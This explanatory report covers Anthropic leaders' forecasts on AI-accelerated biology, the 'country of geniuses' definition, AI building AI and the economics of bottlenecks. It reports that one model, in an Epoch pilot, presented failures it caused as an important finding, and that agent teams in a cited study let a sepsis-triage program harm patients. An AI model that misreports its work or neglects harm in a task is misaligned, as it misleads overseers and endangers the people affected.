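# Anthropic's leaders on compressed scientific progress, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and AI that builds AI

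## Anthropic's leaders and their statements from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Since October 2024 its leaders have made public forecasts about the speed of AI. The best known is that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Later statements concern AI that takes over the work of building AI. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

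### The company and the speakers

Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021 to start Anthropic with five other co-founders. In March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that the group had felt OpenAI's leadership did not take their concerns seriously, so they decided to build the technology their own way.

According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, Amodei holds a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and later served as OpenAI's vice president of research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he began as a biologist looking for better treatments for diseases that had affected his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that search. This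 background helps explain why his forecasts are most detailed on biology.

Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. Jack Clark, another co-founder, is head of public benefit and runs the Anthropic Institute, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes as part research arm and part early-warning system. The Institute studies how AI affects jobs and security and how it is used in AI research. It has promised to publish details of how much AI tools speed up Anthropic's own work.

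All three speak for a company that sells the systems they make forecasts about. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen's report on its October filing for a share sale, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

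A forecast that AI will soon cure most diseases is therefore also a forecast about the value of Anthropic's product. The call for a slowdown is harder to read as advertising, since delay costs a seller of AI models money, but limits can benefit whichever company is ahead when they take effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a version of this complaint within days of the call. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to list its shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

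Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic is an interested party, but it can still be right, and it publishes some information that nobody outside the company could collect. Where outside measurements of the same thing exist, they carry more weight than Anthropic's figures about itself.

### The statements in order

Nine statements carry most of the argument.

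- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.
- December 2025: Kaplan told the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, that humanity would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their successors.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, 20,000 words on the risks of AI and what to do about them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.
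- May 2026: Clark, in a post on AI that builds AI, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He explained the forecast to Axios the same week.
- June 2026: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from the Institute, gave internal figures on how much of the company's engineering and research Claude already does.
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond.
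- 12 September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. The date is that of the news report by Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*.
- November 2026: Amodei followed with the second part of that essay, an outline of possible legislation that includes speed limits on AI building AI.
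- 4 December 2026: Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released figures on how well successive Anthropic models predict text, and discussed whether such figures could serve as a basis for limits.

These documents range from personal guesses to measurements. In the 2024 essay, Amodei calls his predictions guesses, which he hopes are educated, and expects many details to be wrong. He says he has professional experience in biology and neuroscience but calls himself an informed amateur on economic development. Clark's 60% is a personal judgment about a trend. The Institute's June 2026 report contains measurements, most of which Anthropic made of itself, and Kaplan's December article contains a kind of data series that AI companies rarely release.

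### Language models, agents and self-improvement

Claude is a large language model, a system that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted during training.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the training program compares these with the piece that follows and adjusts the model's parameters to make that piece slightly more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a model can predict well takes less space to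 store. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan's December article was a reply to him.

The usual score for this stage is the loss, the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another form of the same result, equal to *e* raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely options.

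Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, an automatic check or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. Kaplan notes that in this stage models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this. Both stages use large amounts of compute, the industry's word for the calculations that specialised chips perform.

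A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an AI agent keeps working until it judges its task complete. The agent is a language model with tools and a goal, running in a loop. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and decides on the next command. Anthropic describes how its own staff moved from chatbots to agents. They wrote code by hand until 2023 and copied short snippets from chatbots for the next two years. Agents that could write and edit whole files arrived in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents.

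Agents matter here because building an AI model is work done largely at a computer. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). An agent that can do part of this work can help build a better model, which then makes a better agent. This feedback loop can operate while people still make the important decisions.

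People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, even within Anthropic. The company defines it as requiring an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". In September, Amodei applied the term to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are compatible because the June one was about full autonomy and the September one was about partial automation. By November, Amodei was writing of "full recursive self-improvement" when he meant the fully autonomous kind. It is clearer to use "feedback loop" when AI helps build its successor and "recursive self-improvement" when it needs no human work to do so.

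Clark described an intelligence explosion to Axios as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed. Recursive self-improvement could cause one, but whether it would depends on how hard each further step is. Suppose a system needs twelve months to build its successor. If every successor works twice as fast as its maker and the job stays equally hard, the next generations take six months, then three, then one and a half, and the entire series, however long, fits into 24 months. If the job instead doubles in difficulty each time, every generation takes twelve months and the pace never rises, even though no human is doing any of the work. This example leaves out chips and electricity, and Anthropic lists chip production and the growth of power grids among the things that might hold progress back, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

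### Two different speeds

Much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from conflating how fast AI changes science and the world with how fast AI improves AI.

Biology and AI research face different obstacles. In biology, as Amodei points out, cell cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years. AI research has its own delays, but most of its experiments are programs running on chips, so more chips allow more experiments at once. An engineer at Anthropic who produces several times as much code as before has not brought any drug closer to approval, and in general the speed of either field is weak evidence about the speed of the other.

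The speed at which AI improves AI helps determine when "powerful AI" arrives and how much further it improves afterwards. Amodei uses that term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In his 2024 essay, he largely left the arrival date aside. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and his forecast of 5 to 10 years started only from its arrival. He also rejected the idea that an intelligence building on itself would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run.

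By that reasoning, even after an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, progress would still be limited by the speed of laboratories and hospitals. Clark expects institutions to slow progress too. He told Axios that they have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asked how to widen them before the abundance arrives. The length of the delay is open to dispute, since a sufficiently capable AI might find experiments that run faster or need fewer human subjects. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually get around many such obstacles, but never the laws of physics.

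## What "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" means and when it was expected

Amodei's forecast for biology starts when powerful AI arrives, so checking it requires a definition of powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated in full the definition he had given in October 2024. It describes an AI model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with six properties.

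- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
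- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new equipment for its own use.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for other software or the physical world.
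- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

An AI with intelligence, interfaces and autonomy would be like a single brilliant remote worker. "Country" refers to many copies of that AI, working fast and able to cooperate.

### Powerful AI, AGI and superintelligence

The more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but there is no agreed test for it. Amodei dislikes the term because he thinks it is imprecise and has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He offered "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another substitute. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that "Greg says AGI is here", meaning OpenAI's president, Greg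 Brockman. Nobody could prove or disprove Brockman's claim without an agreed definition, which supports Amodei's complaint that the term is imprecise.

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Arena Magazine noted that other people might call Amodei's powerful AI either AGI or superintelligence, and it has features of both. Each copy is well above the human average, which AGI need not be, but Amodei compares the copies with human geniuses and expects them to run into ordinary practical limits. His definition also covers deployment, which the other two terms leave out. A model of the same ability that could run in only a hundred copies would be AGI by most accounts, but that would be too few copies to count as a "country of geniuses".

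In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts "powerful AI" as a workable alternative to "AGI" but objects to how Amodei uses it. Mowshowitz argues that a country of geniuses would immediately work on better AI, so it makes little sense to ask what the world would look like after several years at that level. Amodei agrees that powerful AI would probably help build even more powerful AI, but he expects practical limits to reduce the effect on the rest of science.

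### How much work the copies could do

At the low end of Amodei's ranges, one million copies work at 10 times human speed:

1,000,000 × 10 = 10,000,000

In one hour, a million copies running at 10 times human speed do ten million hours of human work, as much as ten million people working nonstop. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while software can run for all of them, so matching the copies would take about 44 million employees. At 100 times human speed, the same copies would do as many hours of work as 100 million people working nonstop.

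In the January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. The country could take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. Taken literally, that equals the working time of 500 million people, though he may have meant the 50 million to include the speed advantage. Amodei presented these numbers as part of a thought experiment about national security, not as an estimate.

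Speed and numbers help in different ways. Suppose a problem would take a person ten years of thought, with every step depending on the one before. A copy of the model working at 10 times human speed would finish in one year. A million more copies would not shorten that year unless they could split the problem or try other routes. Ten million people thinking at ordinary speed would still need ten years.

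The speed range comes from how fast AI handles text. In 2024 Amodei observed that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Using a computer takes longer, since the model must look at the screen, act and wait for the result. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 75 minutes for an earlier model. A model that writes at 50 times human speed may therefore have a much smaller speed advantage on a whole job.

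### Whether copies make a country

Unlike ten million people, who have each had a different education, copies of one model have all had the same training, so a blind spot in one copy is probably in all of them.

A standard formula in statistics gives a sense of how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding advisers. Suppose *n* advisers estimate the same quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. The average of their answers is then as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent answers, which approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. With illustrative correlations of 0.1 and 0.5, a million advisers are worth about ten and two independent ones, respectively. The formula applies when all the copies judge the same question. If they work on a million separate tasks, they still complete a million tasks, but one shared flaw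 can spoil a large part of the work.

Amodei has made a similar point about safety. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he doubts that AI systems could keep one another in check, because they share training techniques that "may fail in a correlated way" and may all derive from a very small number of base models. His definition allows some groups of copies to be trained for special purposes, which would restore some variety. Mowshowitz also expects sameness to have an advantage, because sufficiently advanced copies of one model might coordinate almost perfectly, which people cannot do.

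Current models do not coordinate like that by default. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model, with one as manager and eight as programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

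With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. However, on a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

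Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm it would do, or try to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news job, the link was weaker. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

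The study covers only Claude models, and it measures which goal a team favours. A program that misses more sepsis cases is also cheaper to run, so the result does not mean that teams get less done. The title of the earlier study by Shen and colleagues, which supplied the data for both jobs, describes AI organisations as "more effective but less aligned than individual agents". The results also bear on Amodei's sixth property. The copies collaborated as humans do, including a familiar human failing, and they needed a better organisation to overcome it, so a country of geniuses would need institutions too.

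### How far AI had come by December 2026

The third property, autonomy, has the best record of outside measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses it as a time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* hours is

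1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where *H* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, so a model with a one-week horizon may need only hours for a week-long task. It also fails at half of such tasks, so an employer would probably not consider it able to do a week's work alone. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of 10 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

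Progress has nevertheless been fast. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, highlighted METR's newer figures, in which the horizons of models released from 2024 onwards doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace, two more doublings would take the 50% horizon from a week to a month in about seven months. The best guess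 in *METR Time Horizons* had been a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but there was little sign of one by November.

However, lengthening tasks by the same factor does not always make them harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for extrapolations from the early years of METR's chart than for the climb from five hours to a week, which lies beyond the range where difficulty hardly rose.

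A larger doubt is whether performance on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. For September 2026, he cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading 80% horizon. OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes and Google's about 9, so the estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours was converted from general benchmark scores rather than measured by METR, and employees may give AI some tasks that no model could complete. Naam answers both objections, which together would have to explain a more than hundredfold difference.

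METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on them. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the criteria they would use for a human employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged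 65%.

Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have earned their points on the easier parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. But the researchers had already dropped basic chart-making as a task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

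The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task.

Epoch's standard, a competent professional, is far below Amodei's. But in mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and by December AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one ability or several, and his definition works best if it is one. The models of December 2026 were superb at tasks where a computer could check the answer but mediocre at tasks where a person had to judge it. METR (2026) saw a similar division in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it called a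 substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Anthropic could review and edit that assessment before METR approved it.

Models only partly meet the remaining properties in the definition. They have the interfaces of a remote worker, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 falls short of the required standard, which is more skill than the most capable humans. This weakness with software also limits a model's ability to run a laboratory, because it has to control the equipment through a computer. Amodei based the millions of copies on the size of computer clusters projected for about 2027, so that part of the definition was not yet expected. On the public evidence, powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026, mainly because models fell short in judgment and in reliability over long tasks.

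### The forecast dates and how to score them

In October 2024 Amodei said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said it would possibly arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Anthropic made the firmest of these statements in its March 2025 recommendations to the US government, which said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

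In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive that soon and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. In June 2026 he said powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observation that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power.

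The early end of Amodei's forecast has moved later. In October 2024 it was the start of 2026, about 15 months away. By June 2026, 20 months later, it was still 12 months away. In the January essay he presented "1–2 years" as a repetition of what he had written in 2024, but the same interval from a later start gives a later date. His confidence rose over the same period, as he says in a footnote, and he has not withdrawn the outer limit of 2030.

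He expects powerful AI soon mainly because models have improved smoothly for a decade at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure", and he thinks a few more years of this would put AI ahead of people at essentially everything. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of building its successors. The weak point in this argument is that the record covers only skills that can be measured. METR and Epoch found models weakest at work that is hard to score automatically, and smooth progress on benchmarks is poor evidence about such work.

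News reports have sometimes made the forecast sound more certain than it was. Axios described a "strong belief" that within a year or two we will face a country of geniuses. Fortune (2026) kept the uncertainty, reporting that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years". Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei had written "could" rather than "probably will". He worried that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere, and that people would accuse Amodei of a stupid prediction if nothing arrived by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by then at less than 10%.

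A statement that something could happen by a certain date is fairly scored as a probability, because it isn't refuted when the date passes. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Amodei gave no number, but suppose his "decent chance" of arrival within two years means 40%. If powerful AI fails to arrive, he scores 0.16 and a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01. If it does arrive, he scores 0.36 and the other forecaster 0.81. One missed date would count only mildly against Amodei, but a long run of missed "a year or two away" forecasts would count heavily.

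Anthropic's March 2025 statement is easier to judge because the company said what it expected. The period it named had not ended by early December 2026, but a model would have had to improve very quickly within a few months to have all six properties in time.

Each delay in the arrival of powerful AI also postpones the test of Amodei's forecast for biology. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the 5 to 10 years in his forecast would end between the end of 2032 and the end of 2037.

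## The marginal returns to intelligence and what limits them

Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a more general account of what extra intelligence can speed up, which lies between two views he rejects. The first is that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which he rules out because hardware and experiments take time. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because a lack of real-world data or the slowness of society already limits progress. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the second as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems where a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

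Amodei describes the middle ground using an idea from economics, marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. The marginal return to pilots is the extra flying that one more pilot makes possible while the number of planes stays the same. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, and how soon. His argument has four steps.

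1. Most results need several inputs, and intelligence is only one of them.
2. In many fields intelligence is scarce today, so a large addition would speed them up a great deal.
3. Once intelligence is plentiful, some other input becomes the limiting factor, and further intelligence adds less.
4. Given time, people and AI systems can use intelligence to loosen many of the other limits.

If all four hold, the gains are large but delayed, and vary by field. Hardly anyone disputes that results need several inputs, but the critics disagree with Amodei about how scarce intelligence is now and how quickly it can ease the other limits.

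### The five limiting factors

Amodei calls his list of limiting factors a guess. It has five entries.

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. A project such as a cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
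- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Even an extremely powerful AI could predict most of them only slightly further ahead than people with computers can now.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, which work well technically but have had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears.
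- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Physical laws are the only absolute limit on the list, and current technology is far from reaching some of them. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use thousands of times more.

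Amodei expects the other limits to hold intelligence back severely at first, but to give way to some extent as it "increasingly routes around" them over time. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or help governments improve the clinical trial system. He gives no general rate, but writes that the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

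### How a ceiling arises

The effect of speeding up only part of a job is a standard problem in computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share. Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole job:

S = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that part gets, and S is the overall speedup. S stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* becomes.

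A ten-year research project might involve six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the six years shrink to about 22 days, but the four years of waiting remain. The project then takes 4.06 years, which is about 2.5 times faster. Making the thinking another ten times faster would save only about 20 more days. To finish in one year, a tenfold speedup, the team would also have to cut the waiting to about 11 months.

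*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, makes the same point with a shopping trip. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect far more from superintelligence than Amodei does. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour picking out groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the three-hour trip to 72 minutes, again a 2.5-fold gain.

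Amdahl's law keeps thinking and waiting strictly apart. Real researchers can trade one for the other to some extent, since a chemist who plans better may need fewer reactions. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. A common one is

Y = (*a*·I^ρ + (1 − *a*)·X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, I is intelligence, X is everything else, *a* is the weight on intelligence, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The usual measure of this ease is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. In that case ρ is negative, so I^ρ shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, and output approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ)·X.

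Amdahl's law is the special case with an elasticity of 0.5. The table below uses the weight from the ten-year project, *a* = 0.6, and holds everything except intelligence fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 100 times the intelligence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.71 | 5.8 times | 9.9 times |
| 0.83 | 9.4 times | 98 times |
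| 1 | 16 times | none |

A modest change in the elasticity moves the ceiling from trivial to enormous, and good estimates are hard to find. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a complaint that no good estimate exists for AI research. It also cites Oberfield and Raval's 2014 figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times if the two inputs have equal weight. The figure could be quite different for thought and experiments in a laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the risk of bottlenecks in AI research as dependent on how strongly its inputs complement one another.

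The formula also helps explain what Amodei means by routing around a limit. The ceiling is a multiple of X, so if intelligence produces better instruments or quicker trials, X grows and the ceiling rises.

### Faster projects and more projects

A field's output depends on how many projects run at once as well as on how long each one takes. A field that always has 100 projects under way, each taking ten years, completes ten a year. If each project took 4.06 years, the field would complete about 25 a year, and with 1,000 projects under way it would complete about 246. Output would then be almost 25 times as high, although each project would be only about 2.5 times as fast.

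Even with more projects running, no result arrives before the first 4.06 years are over, and if each discovery depends on the one before, three in a row still take more than 12 years. Millions of copies of an AI would supply the scientists for 1,000 projects, but the additional projects would also need laboratories, technicians and patients, and somebody would have to pay for ten times as many incubators.

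This distinction explains why Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one. Although 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both a hundredfold gain, the longer period leaves time for several rounds of experiments in sequence, while a single year may not be enough for even one long animal study. Amodei describes this as an unavoidable delay with "massive parallelism" possible on top of it.

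Parallel work can sometimes shorten a single project too. A laboratory looking for the one gene in 1,000 that causes a defect could test ten at a time in 100 rounds, or all 1,000 in one round if it can afford to. This works because no test depends on the result of another.

### Four hard cases

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, a forecast stays useful for log₂(*E*/*e*) days, where *e* is the initial error and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely adds only about 20 days. This supports Amodei's claim about prediction, but people can often manage without a long forecast. Operators keep the James Webb Space Telescope near an unstable point in the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth by making small course corrections every few weeks, without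 needing to know where it would drift in ten years.

In particle physics, the limit follows from Bayes' rule. The odds between theories A and B after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by P(data | A)/P(data | B). If both theories predict the same results in every experiment physicists can afford, that ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A superintelligent physicist could look for overlooked differences between the theories or for a cheaper test, but might still need a new machine. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it up in 2008. Amodei's suggestion that AI could speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator is plausible, but the limits would then be tunnelling, magnets and budgets rather than thinking.

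Clinical trials have more room for improvement. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the difference in average results divided by the standard deviation among patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, and he cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. Better drugs would make trials smaller and cheaper, but they would not shorten a trial that measures five-year survival unless doctors found an earlier sign that reliably predicted it.

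Election forecasting faces a different kind of human constraint. The law usually sets the date, so intelligence cannot bring the result forward, and forecasters must rely on polls and other incomplete evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from vast amounts of calculation, and that good teams are already close to the irreducible error, which remains even after the best possible use of the available data. If the evidence supports no more than a 60% chance for the favourite, even a perfect forecaster cannot get the expected Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, below 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 without better evidence.

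*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says this prediction is already failing. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do much better than expert teams, so AI matching those teams would not refute them. If they are right about the irreducible error, AI forecasters should level off near the human score. A clear and lasting AI lead would show that they are wrong.

### Economists who expect tighter limits

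Cowen replied to Amodei's essay in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the month the essay appeared. He agreed with much of it but expected slower progress, because he judged human imperfections, institutions and laws to be more binding than Amodei did. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) gave the example that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the constraint becomes the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them.

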